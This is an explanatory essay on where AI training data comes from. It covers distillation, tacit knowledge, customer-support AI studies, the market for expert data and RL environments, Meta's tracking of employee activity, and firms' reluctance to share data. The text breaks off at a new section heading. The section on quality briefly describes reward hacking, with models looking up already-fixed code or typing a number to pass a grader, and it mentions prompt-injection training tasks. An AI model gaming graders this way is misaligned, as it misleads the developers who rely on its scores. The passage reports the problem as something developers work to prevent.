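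Distillation works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, reports that when developers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of answers can be enough, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Ho estimates that distillation cuts the computation needed for a broad range of skills several-fold. He doubts that this makes up for having a tenth of the leaders' computation, though he describes the evidence as patchy.

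But rivals copy methods quickly as well. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes rivals reverse-engineering a leader's methods, and finds that the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation. Fast catch-up is therefore weak evidence that data is what drives progress.

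Millidge agrees with Patel that data is important but thinks distillation explains little of the catch-up. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, and that the big gains then come from its own attempts at tasks. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model without this starting point, though less efficiently. Millidge thinks the harder problem is building varied tasks and verifiers that a model can't exploit. If he is right, rivals can't get some of the most valuable data by querying a model, and Patel's argument loses one of its premises. Millidge isn't neutral, since Zyphra also trains on the output of other companies' models.

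The four-month gap may also understate how far behind the followers are, because distilled models can do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate and the benchmark results could both be accurate, because general benchmarks are a poor measure of hacking skill.

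Depue expects training data to become increasingly private, which would give the companies that own it a lasting advantage. That advantage would be smaller if rivals could recover much of the data's value through distillation, which means training on another model's answers. We could better test Patel's argument if the leading companies stopped selling access to their strongest models. Followers should then soon fall further behind if they depend mainly on distillation, but they should hardly slow down if Millidge is right.

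## What do people know that the training data leaves out?

Distillation and filtering can't supply a skill that isn't already in another model or in written text. Even jobs that produce a lot of text involve unwritten skills, which philosophers, sociologists and economists were studying long before AI developers wanted them as training data.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher. He summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that a cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a mistaken idea, of how she keeps her balance.

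As Polanyi explained in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), skilled people rely on details that they aren't attending to. Someone who recognises a friend relies on the shape of the eyes and mouth but attends to the person. Shifting attention to the details usually makes performance worse, as when a player looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke. Experts who are asked to explain a judgement have to describe details they don't normally attend to, so their answers are likely to be incomplete. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students still have to learn at the bedside how to recognise them.

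What gets left out can depend on the kind of record. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice. He recognised the man only when they showed him a film of the man walking. The film contained a cue that the photographs lacked, though Fuchs couldn't have described it.

Polanyi allowed that instruments can record details that a person can't report. In one experiment he cites, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they couldn't feel it. The researchers detected the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. But he thought this kind of analysis was always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered each movement must still find the knack of combining them.

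### Could a recording capture it?

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject of tacit knowledge by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it from being explicit.

Collins calls the first kind relational. People could put this knowledge into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realize anyone needs to hear it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, he says that much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. A recording could capture most of it. Filming people at work may do better than interviewing them, since a film includes steps they wouldn't think to mention, provided someone points the camera at the right thing.

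Somatic knowledge, like the ability to balance on a bicycle, is held in the body. Collins thinks science can in principle make it explicit. Ordinary video would miss much of it because pressure and muscle tension are hard to see. A good record would need other sensors, and even a good record of human movements might be of limited use to a robot with a different body.

Collective knowledge belongs to a community. Collins gives the examples of using a language and cycling in traffic, which depends on what other road users expect. In his account, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat bread. A recording can show many loaves that people accepted or rejected, but it doesn't contain the standard itself, which may change with the occasion. Collins wrote that nobody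 could foresee how to make this kind of knowledge explicit, though he allowed that a scientific breakthrough might change that.

Language models now use language fluently, even though using language was one of his examples of collective knowledge. This doesn't strictly refute him, because the models learned from examples and nobody has made the rules explicit. But it does show that a machine can pick up some collective knowledge from recordings before anyone can explain it.

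Collins doubts that the models understand much. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), he and Thorne argue that models come to answer certain puzzles correctly because people have written more about those puzzles or put in corrections by hand, not because the models reason better. They invented a version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about choosing between three doors, and found that a panel of models answered it very differently from a panel of people. One puzzle is weak evidence about reasoning in general, but their explanation supports recording more discussions. If models improve when people write a discussion down, writing down more of them should improve the models further.

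According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne also argue that scientists judge which papers to take seriously partly through conversation in small, closed groups, which language models can't currently reach. A microphone could capture the words if the group agreed, but it is an open question whether the words would be enough for a model that has never taken part in such a group.

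### From rules to examples

Tacit knowledge became a problem for AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules to problems such as diagnosing infections. The rules had to come from specialists, so engineers interviewed them at length. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, called acquiring knowledge the critical bottleneck in AI. Some expert systems did well on narrow problems, but the rules were expensive to collect and maintain, and the programs often failed on cases their builders hadn't foreseen. One reason, on Polanyi's account, may be that the specialists could report the rules they knew about but not the cues they relied on without noticing.

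In 2014 the economist David Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Computers replaced many of the people who did bookkeeping and data entry because programmers could write down the steps of that work, which they couldn't do for persuading a client or cleaning a cluttered room. Autor argued that this helps explain why employment grew in highly paid professional work and low-paid service work while many jobs in between disappeared.

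Machine learning gets round the paradox because nobody has to state the rule. Take a cook who decides whether a quiche is done. The blog Nintil uses this example and notes that the cook may mention brown patches and a certain smell without being able to say exactly how much of either is right. Let s stand for what the cook sees, m for what she smells, and y for her decision, so that

y = f(s, m)

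The builder of an expert system needs the rule f, but a learning program can estimate f from many recorded cases of s, m and y.

The cases must include whatever the decision depended on. If the recording is a video, m is missing, and the program can at best learn how often the cook took out a quiche that looked like this one. More video makes that estimate more accurate but doesn't supply the smell. Video is enough when the decision depends only on appearance, and Nintil suggests that people can learn to judge doneness by watching it repeatedly. The program also needs some sign of which decisions turned out well, or it will learn to imitate the average cook.

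### What a model learned from customer-support chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known field study of whether a model can learn and spread unwritten practice. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who worked for a large software company or its contractors and answered technical questions from American small businesses by text chat. During the study, 1,636 of the agents gained access to an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents.

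The assistant was a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, trained further on the company's past chats. Each chat was labeled with its outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Those agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution and knew when to reassure a frustrated customer, and nobody had to write rules for the assistant to do either.

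The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so some members of a team had it months before others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's work changed after getting the assistant with how work changed over the same period for agents without it, adjusting for experience. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, or 0.30 from a baseline of 1.97.

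| Group of agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All agents with access | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than one year in the job | No effect |

New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. For the most skilled agents, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved both fell slightly.

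We would expect this pattern if the model had learned what the best agents do and passed it on to the others. But ready-made replies also save typing time, and the links to technical documents gave agents knowledge that was already written down. Two other findings make it unlikely that these explain the whole pattern. The less skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones. And during outages, when the assistant gave no suggestions, agents who had used it for some months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This effect was concentrated among those who had followed its advice closely, but outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy.

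Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the results. The company had earlier run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, and the gains there were similar. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the treated workers with everyone else.

A larger experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba avoids this problem. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 support agents in their first year. Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant for four weeks in 2024. The agents with access identified customers' problems 8.2% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change. Weaker agents again gained the most. The top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers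 come back with the same problem, possibly because the assistant disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

The Alibaba result confirms that such tools narrow the gap between workers, but it gives less support to the idea that they spread expertise. If the weaker agents had learned to solve problems as the best ones do, fewer customers should have come back. However, the experiment isn't a close test of that idea, because Alibaba's assistant made suggestions only early in a chat and the procedures for solving each problem were already fairly standard.

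The first study also shows how the gains depend on the number of recorded cases. The assistant shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics and by 14% on moderately rare ones, where agents had less experience of their own. It made no suggestions on topics with too little training data. Top agents also increasingly followed its suggestions, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that this could leave fewer original solutions for training later versions, though they found no decline during the study.

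### Describing a task and doing it

Customer support by text chat is unusually easy to learn from, because almost everything the agent does is in the transcript. Most work leaves a much less complete record. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the training data consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps themselves. There are plenty of articles about how to raise money from investors, but no large public collection of the meetings, calculations and messages through which founders did it. Reed compares training on such material to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

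Programming is his main exception. A programmer's work consists largely of text, and millions of programmers have put theirs online. A model that learns to predict code is learning to write it, whereas a model that learns to predict a president's biography isn't learning to govern. The same goes for language in general, because models learned mostly from ordinary writing, which records people using a language, rather than from grammar books, which describe it.

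Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, reaching AI's current ability at programming with the same researchers and chips would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is a year's full-time work for about five million people. He believes that developers face a similar lack of data for most other tasks. He argues that a more efficient learning method wouldn't solve this, because even a model that needs very few examples can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

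The number is only a guess, and the distinction is less sharp than Reed makes it. Models acquire some practical skills from text about other things. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), David Hugh-Jones points out that people who read an internet forum develop a feel for its culture that they couldn't put into words, so text can carry tacit knowledge that nobody meant to record. He also finds it remarkable that a model performs so well when told to act like a senior developer, given that it has never met a client. Coding models can often use an unfamiliar software library after reading its manual, and a manual is a description in Reed's sense.

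The manual works because the model has already seen a lot of programming and needs to learn only what is new about this library. Descriptions may also help a lot in other fields when a task combines skills that people have recorded elsewhere. They are probably least useful when success depends on reactions that the text doesn't contain. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, for which the internet has plenty of strategy advice. He says that Claude writes persuasively about the game but doesn't play it very well, because it has learned to produce advice that sounds good. This is his impression of one game, and nobody seems to have tested the general claim by training similar models, some on descriptions of a task and others on records of it being done.

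Even for programming, the record is incomplete. Like the finished spreadsheets in Forethought's example, public code shows little of how people made it. In May 2026, Reed himself cited these gaps to explain why companies couldn't yet hire coding agents as outright replacements for engineers.

Depue goes further and says that today's models would surely be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if developers had equally complete data on them. He may be right, but legal advice has no equivalent of the test suites that check code, so models might still be worse at it even with equally complete data.

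### Four reasons the data is missing

Depue calls everything absent from the web the internet's "dark matter". Different parts of it are missing for different reasons, and more recording would help with only some of them.

Some of the missing data already exists but is private, like the support chats that trained the first assistant. Nintil gives another example from laboratory work, where suppliers may make buyers sign agreements not to reveal what they paid for chemicals and equipment. AI developers could use such records as soon as the owners agreed, so the obstacles are price, trust and law, which the next section covers.

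Other knowledge is in people's heads and would be easy to write down. Nintil describes trying to repeat a 2019 gene therapy experiment on mice. The published paper omits the anaesthetic and the temperature settings for a standard laboratory test, and it describes the food of the untreated mice only as a normal diet. The researchers could supply each missing detail in a minute, but there are many of them, and an outsider may not know which ones to ask about until the experiment has failed.

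A recording can also capture some knowledge only in part. Researchers in the West once failed to reproduce Russian measurements of a property of sapphire. Collins found that success depended on greasing the fine thread that held the sample, and that a Russian scientist did this by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A video would have shown the gesture, but not why some people's skin grease worked and other people's didn't. The Glasgow team discovered this difference by trial and error and noted it in its laboratory books as "Fred-grease" and "George-grease". Collins suggested that scientists at least publish how many attempts a measurement took and how long each one lasted. This wouldn't pass on the skill, but others would know how much practice to expect.

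Finally, some of the knowledge missing from the training data is also unknown to people. American engineers spent years and millions of dollars trying to recreate Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, decades after production had stopped. They had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on it, but the process depended on an impurity that nobody on the original team had known about. Interviewing or filming the original workers could not have revealed it, although a chemical analysis of their ingredients might have.

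Reed puts many commercial and military questions in this last group, such as which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most. People find out by building and flying the drones, and he doubts a simulation could replace this. Human experts don't have the answers either, so collecting their know-how would at most help an AI system decide which designs to try first.

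## How is expert know-how turned into training data, and who will share it?

AI developers now spend billions of dollars a year getting professionals to record what they know. They have had less success getting companies to hand over existing records. Forethought uses the example of building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Developers can collect data on this task in at least six ways, and each leaves something out.

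Suppose an analyst wants to estimate what a chain of shops is worth. She enters its past results, forecasts sales, costs and cash for five years, and works out a price from the forecast. She removes the sale of a building from last year's profit because it won't happen again. She first assumes that sales will grow by 8% a year, but lowers the figure to 5% when she realises that 8% would take more new shops than the company can afford. The finished spreadsheet contains the 5%, but not the 8% or her reason for dropping it.

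### Six ways to record one task

A developer can pay an expert to do the task and explain each step. According to Forethought, OpenAI's Project Mercury has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A demonstration can include the sale of the building and the change of growth rate, if the expert thinks to write them down. But she may leave out the false start, and on Polanyi's account she can't report cues she relied on without noticing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI. One interviewee said developers were using more demonstrations for some purposes, and these are most practical when good examples are easy to produce but attempts are hard to grade. A company valuation, for example, is hard to grade.

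Developers can also collect work that people did for other reasons. According to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, reports in January 2026 described OpenAI asking contractors for real spreadsheets and presentations from past jobs, with the confidential material removed. These files are finished products, so they don't show how the work was done, and removing the confidential material may also remove facts needed to understand the figures.

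A rubric is a list of points that a good answer should satisfy. For the chain of shops, it might award points for taking out the sale of the building and for choosing a growth rate the company can afford. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how developers hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers to design tasks, write expected solutions and rubrics, and sometimes grade the results. The contracts typically last at least three months. People still write most rubrics, although some start-ups are trying to get models to write them.

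A rubric lists what an expert looks for in someone else's work, and a developer can use it to grade any number of attempts. It doesn't show how to do the work, and it omits any fault the expert didn't foresee, so a model could meet every criterion with a forecast that no investor would believe.

To make an RL environment, a supplier builds a working copy of the spreadsheet program and adds tasks and a grader. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model has to summarise revenue by region in a table, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One copy of the program can support hundreds of such tasks. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'* describes developers similarly teaching models to use other office software, including programs for customer databases and health records.

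An environment captures how the software responds to each action, and the model can find its own way of doing the task. But a company's value, unlike its revenue by region, has no single right answer. Two competent analysts might choose growth rates of 4% and 6%, and a grader that accepts only the reference figure of 5% would mark both wrong. The environment also lacks the analyst's colleagues and clients unless the supplier simulates them.

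A screen recording would show the analyst typing 8%, reading about the company's plans for new shops and changing the figure to 5%. It wouldn't include her reasons or a conversation with a colleague who warned her about the cost of new shops. Someone would also have to judge whether the finished model was any good.

The sixth source is the log of an AI product that people already use at work. If an assistant inside the spreadsheet proposes 8% and the analyst changes it to 5%, the log pairs a real mistake with its correction, and nobody has to be paid to produce it. Kourabi and Patel say that data from users lets Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, train competitive models without the resources of the largest developers. Google could do something similar with its spreadsheet program, though they think internal politics stand in the way. However, a user may accept a suggestion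 simply because they are in a hurry, and the log misses whatever the analyst did outside the product.

### What developers pay

Mercor, founded in 2023, is one of the largest companies that find experts for AI developers. Zhidongxi's *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

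Mercor says it pays experts an average of $111 an hour and more than $4 million a day in total, according to *How Much Doctors and Lawyers Earn Training AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS. That comes to about 36,000 hours of work a day, or 13 million a year, the full-time work of roughly 6,600 people. The company also claims to have more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, so most of them can't be doing much paid work. By comparison, Reed guessed that recreating the programming data on the internet would take tens of billions of hours.

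The highest rates are well above the average. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys up to $400 an hour in October. Prices for RL environments vary with how realistic they are.

| What the developer buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of a finance expert's time | $60 to $180 | Dagens PS |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
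| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One RL task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A supplier's contract for three months | Often hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | Barber and Denain |

If a spreadsheet program cost $300,000 to copy and supported 300 tasks, the copy would add $1,000 to the cost of each task. Using the copy for more tasks or keeping it for later models would lower that cost. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which developers pay for once and can then reuse.

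Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as a copy that the supplier can also sell to others, according to two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain. Non-exclusive sales may help rivals catch up by letting them buy data that they can't get through distillation. Kourabi and Patel believe that the American supplier Surge also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments greatly helped their models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* says that Mercor is also looking for Chinese customers.

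### How large the market could become

Depue estimates current spending with outside suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and forecasts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. The current figure is plausible, since Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* estimates outside spending at $9.3 billion in 2026, including data for evaluating and deploying AI systems as well as training them.

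The forecast of $100 billion in four years is much harder to defend. Reaching it from $7 billion would take growth of 94% a year, while Slator expects 18%, which would bring the market to about $21.5 billion in 2031. Mercor has recently grown faster than 94% a year, with annualized revenue rising from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months, but some of that growth may be business that other suppliers lost. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, and several developers later stopped using it after Meta absorbed most of the company.

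Depue expects developers to invest as heavily in data as in computation, because free text is running out. OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If that total starts in 2026, it leaves about $114 billion a year for 2028 to 2030, or 3.6 times the 2026 figure. If spending on outside data grew in the same proportion from Slator's $9.3 billion, it would average about $33 billion a year. Depue's forecast therefore requires data's share of spending to roughly triple, unless computation grows much faster elsewhere.

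The developers' own work on data would add to the total. Transformer reports guesses that they use about 20% of their computation to generate data. For OpenAI, that would be more than $6 billion of its planned training budget for 2026. This computation wouldn't count towards Depue's forecast, which is about paying people and collecting data.

Kang reached a very different result in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. He estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computation for that year's leading models. However, he compared labelling companies' revenue with the cost of the training runs alone. According to Transformer, developers use most of their research computation on experiments and on producing data, so his comparison leaves out most of the cost of research computation.

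### Keeping the quality up

Barber and Denain's interviewees were most concerned about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model that has to fix a program might look up a later version that programmers had already fixed. If a grader checks only the final value in a spreadsheet, a model could get full marks by typing in a number without building a forecast. Suppliers have to test and repair their graders many times. Models were cheating less than they had a year earlier, but the interviewees still treated resistance to cheating as the main test of quality.

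A task also has to be hard but solvable. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the supplier can check that the task is solvable by asking another expert to try it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so suppliers have to keep producing harder ones.

Suppliers often deliver poor work. One researcher complained that they use AI to copy websites, and that the copies are buggy and useless for training. Another worried that contractors let language models do the work for them, in which case a developer would be paying expert rates for synthetic data. At the AI Engineer World's Fair 2026, a speaker named Cai said that developers use 20 to 30 suppliers because they don't trust any one of them to maintain quality as it produces more.

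Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that the main limit is expertise. His company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Making these tasks requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. He warned that suppliers who try to expand too quickly will produce "slop". Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand for experts is three to four times what his company can supply.

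Both men sell expert data, so they benefit if buyers think it is scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. These accounts may describe different fields, since far more people can build a competent financial model than can find new ways to attack the strongest AI systems.

As models improve, suitable experts will become harder to find in any field, because the tasks have to be difficult for the model. Dagens PS describes how Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge that he is convinced no model will solve within two years. He then puts them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets an answer in half an hour.

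### Is an expensive task worth the money?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for each task, because the computation they use on it costs more than the task itself. They estimate the cost of one training run as follows:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

If developers use the task in five training runs, the computation would cost $2,400, assuming 64 attempts per run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. DeepSeek-R1's training used 64 attempts per task, and $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4. Tasks at the time took about 100,000 tokens per attempt, which would rise to 500,000 after another year of the fivefold growth that Epoch AI had observed. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the computation would cost $96 per run, or $480 over five runs.

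Customer prices probably overstate a developer's cost because they include the seller's profit. The true cost is $15 only if the developer could have sold the same computing capacity at that price. If the true cost is $7.50, the computation costs $1,200 per task.

The general argument still mostly holds. With $2,400 of computation, replacing a $100 task with a $1,000 one raises the total cost from $2,500 to $3,400, which is worth it if the model learns at least 36% more from the better task. With only $480 of computation, the total rises from $580 to $1,480, and the model would have to learn more than two and a half times as much. Expensive tasks therefore make more sense as attempts get longer. But a developer can drop a bad task after the first run, or after a few test attempts, so it needn't waste the whole $2,400.

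The three work at Mechanize, which sells RL environments, and their article ends with a job advertisement for engineers. In August 2025, they predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000 is somewhat lower, though their interviews may have been too early to test the prediction.

Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and five million of them. By comparison, Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub for its V3.2 model.

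### Recording people at work

Recording people at their normal jobs could be much cheaper than hiring experts to make demonstrations. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would do this. iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes* reports that Meta's software would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work programs, and take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted its models to get better at basic computer use, such as choosing from menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Data like this could help a model operate a spreadsheet, but is much less likely to teach it why an analyst would choose a figure such as 5%.

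At first, Meta employees couldn't opt out of having their activity recorded. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 signed a petition against the scheme. They worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce at the time. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes, but this didn't satisfy the protesters.

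Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the suspension on 22 June. Meta still hadn't resumed the programme two months later, and says taking part would be optional if it did. It hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data.

The law was not what stopped Meta's tracking of its workers, since American employers can generally monitor staff if they give notice, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*. Data protection law would make the same scheme harder in Europe, according to Kumari's *Meta to track employee activity on computers to train its AI agents*. Recording is easier when people choose it. The Information's *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* describes AI researchers who record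 their own meetings and computer work in the hope that future models can learn from them. These recordings could be especially useful for automating AI research because they include choices that finished papers and code leave out.

Even willing workers may not produce data that is useful now. McIntyre thinks recordings of experts at work are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods. An hour-long recording of the analyst's screen might contain two important decisions among hundreds of clicks, with nothing to identify them. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to train on them would fail.

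Forethought is much more optimistic. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would capture more than 300 years of experience. Forethought expects a future AI system to learn from messy recordings as well as people learn from messy experience. Nobody has published a large test of training on workplace recordings, so neither side has shown that its view is right. On current evidence, McIntyre's judgement is the better guide to today's methods, while Forethought's estimate depends on a learning method that doesn't exist yet.

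### Why companies keep their data to themselves

For many businesses, the most valuable know-how is whatever their competitors lack. If a bank lets an AI developer train a general model on its analysts' work, every other bank can soon buy a model that works the way those analysts do. AI developers therefore usually promise business customers that they will never train on their data.

Some people suspect that developers secretly train their shared models on business customers' data anyway. *AI value chain*, a document on the blog of the AI company Shisa, found that the contracts contradict this claim and that no public evidence supported it as of July 2026. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of the leading models, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. But a developer caught breaking such a promise could lose its business customers, which gives it a strong reason to comply.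 A reader of Depue's essay expects large companies to insist that developers keep none of their data, and to switch suppliers if they suspect a trick.

If these promises hold, AI developers can't use most product logs from business customers to train shared models. Banks, for example, are among the customers least likely to share logs that show how their analysts correct an AI assistant.

Forethought gives two reasons to think companies will eventually agree to sell their data. The first is that an AI developer could offer more for the data than the company expects to earn by keeping it secret. If a firm's know-how is worth $2 billion in future profits, and a model trained on it could earn $10 billion across the economy, any price between the two leaves both sides better off. The developer could also pay in its own shares. Forethought concedes that today's models create much less value from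 such data, which would explain why few companies are selling.

A high price might not be enough to persuade firms to share their know-how. Chief executives may want to keep running their businesses, or hold out for a larger share of the gains. Holding out should work better when fewer firms have the same knowledge. If five banks know how to value a chain of shops, the AI developer needs only one of them to sell, and the other four then lose their advantage without being paid, so each has a reason to sell first. A firm that alone knows how to make a certain chip is in a much stronger position, because no rival can sell that knowledge before it does.

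Forethought's second argument, which it finds more convincing, is that a developer could train a separate model for each company that only that company could use. The company would keep its advantage, with its know-how now in a model as well as in its employees' heads. Small versions of this already exist. Kourabi and Patel describe an OpenAI service that trains its models on a customer's own tasks, though they believe it is unstable and too expensive for most customers. Start-ups do similar work for about a fifth of the price and often lose money. OpenAI also has a team that builds custom models directly with large companies.

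Separate models would do more for the company's problem than for the general shortage of data. A bank's private model could automate much of the bank's work, but it would not make the next general model any better at banking. Forethought acknowledges that each company's model would also learn more slowly than one trained on the combined data of many firms.

Exclusive deals also depend on trust, and AI developers themselves have little of it. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several of Scale's customers left so that Meta couldn't see what data they wanted. Meta suspended its own work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and hadn't resumed it by July. Companies with valuable secrets have as much reason to be careful. *AI value chain* notes that the governments of France, Germany, Spain and the UK also took steps away from American suppliers in the summer of 2026 because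 they wanted more control over their own technology.

Forethought lists other obstacles. Employees may resist training their replacements, as they did at Meta. Laws on customer data may delay some uses, although Forethought doubts that they will matter much. Companies run by people may also be slow to change. Forethought expects competition to overcome most of this, because once one firm in an industry uses AI successfully, the others will struggle to hold out. It guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of rapidly improving itself and becoming far more capable than it is now. Until then, companies have good reason to refuse to share their know-how.

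### Getting company data into usable form

After a contract is signed, the data still has to be collected and organised. Sarah Constantin, who worked at the data company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, argues that this takes so much human labour at large companies that it will slow AI's effect on the economy. She had heard of a major aircraft manufacturer that kept its quality tests as scans of handwritten forms. In many factories, each machine stores its own measurements, and the team running one machine may not be able to see another machine's data.

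Getting access to a company's data can be harder than selling the software that needs it. Departments may not want internal rivals to see their records, and employees may fear that an analysis will make them look bad. Chipmakers often keep factory data off the internet because they fear industrial espionage. Constantin dealt with one company that expected potential suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it would agree to buy from them. By her account, at least a third of Palantir's staff worked with customers on problems like these.

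Then someone has to clean the data, which means putting it into a consistent form and deciding what to do about gaps and errors. Each new source needs its own negotiation and cleaning, so the work grows roughly in line with the number of sources. Preparing a large business software system for one customer can take a year or more. A developer that wanted to train on the work of a thousand companies would have to repeat much of this for each one.

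Constantin was disappointed when she tried using language models to clean data in 2024, but today's models are far better at writing and testing programs. People in the software industry also objected at the time that large companies were already organising their data for their own purposes. Both points suggest the work will go faster than she expected.

Some of the work depends on facts that even a very good model couldn't get from the data. Constantin gives the example of two identical columns of measurements from a factory machine. They may be copies of one sensor's readings, in which case a programmer can delete one. Or they may come from two sensors that happened to agree because of how someone had set up the machine that day. An AI agent could ask the engineer who runs the machine, but the engineer would need permission to answer and some reason to help.

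## Can models write their own training text?

Developers who can't get enough text from people can have a model write more. Usually the model rewrites a real web page. Rewriting can make the page's contents easier to learn even when it adds no facts. It is much less clear that a model can supply knowledge that no person has recorded.

### One web page, treated four ways

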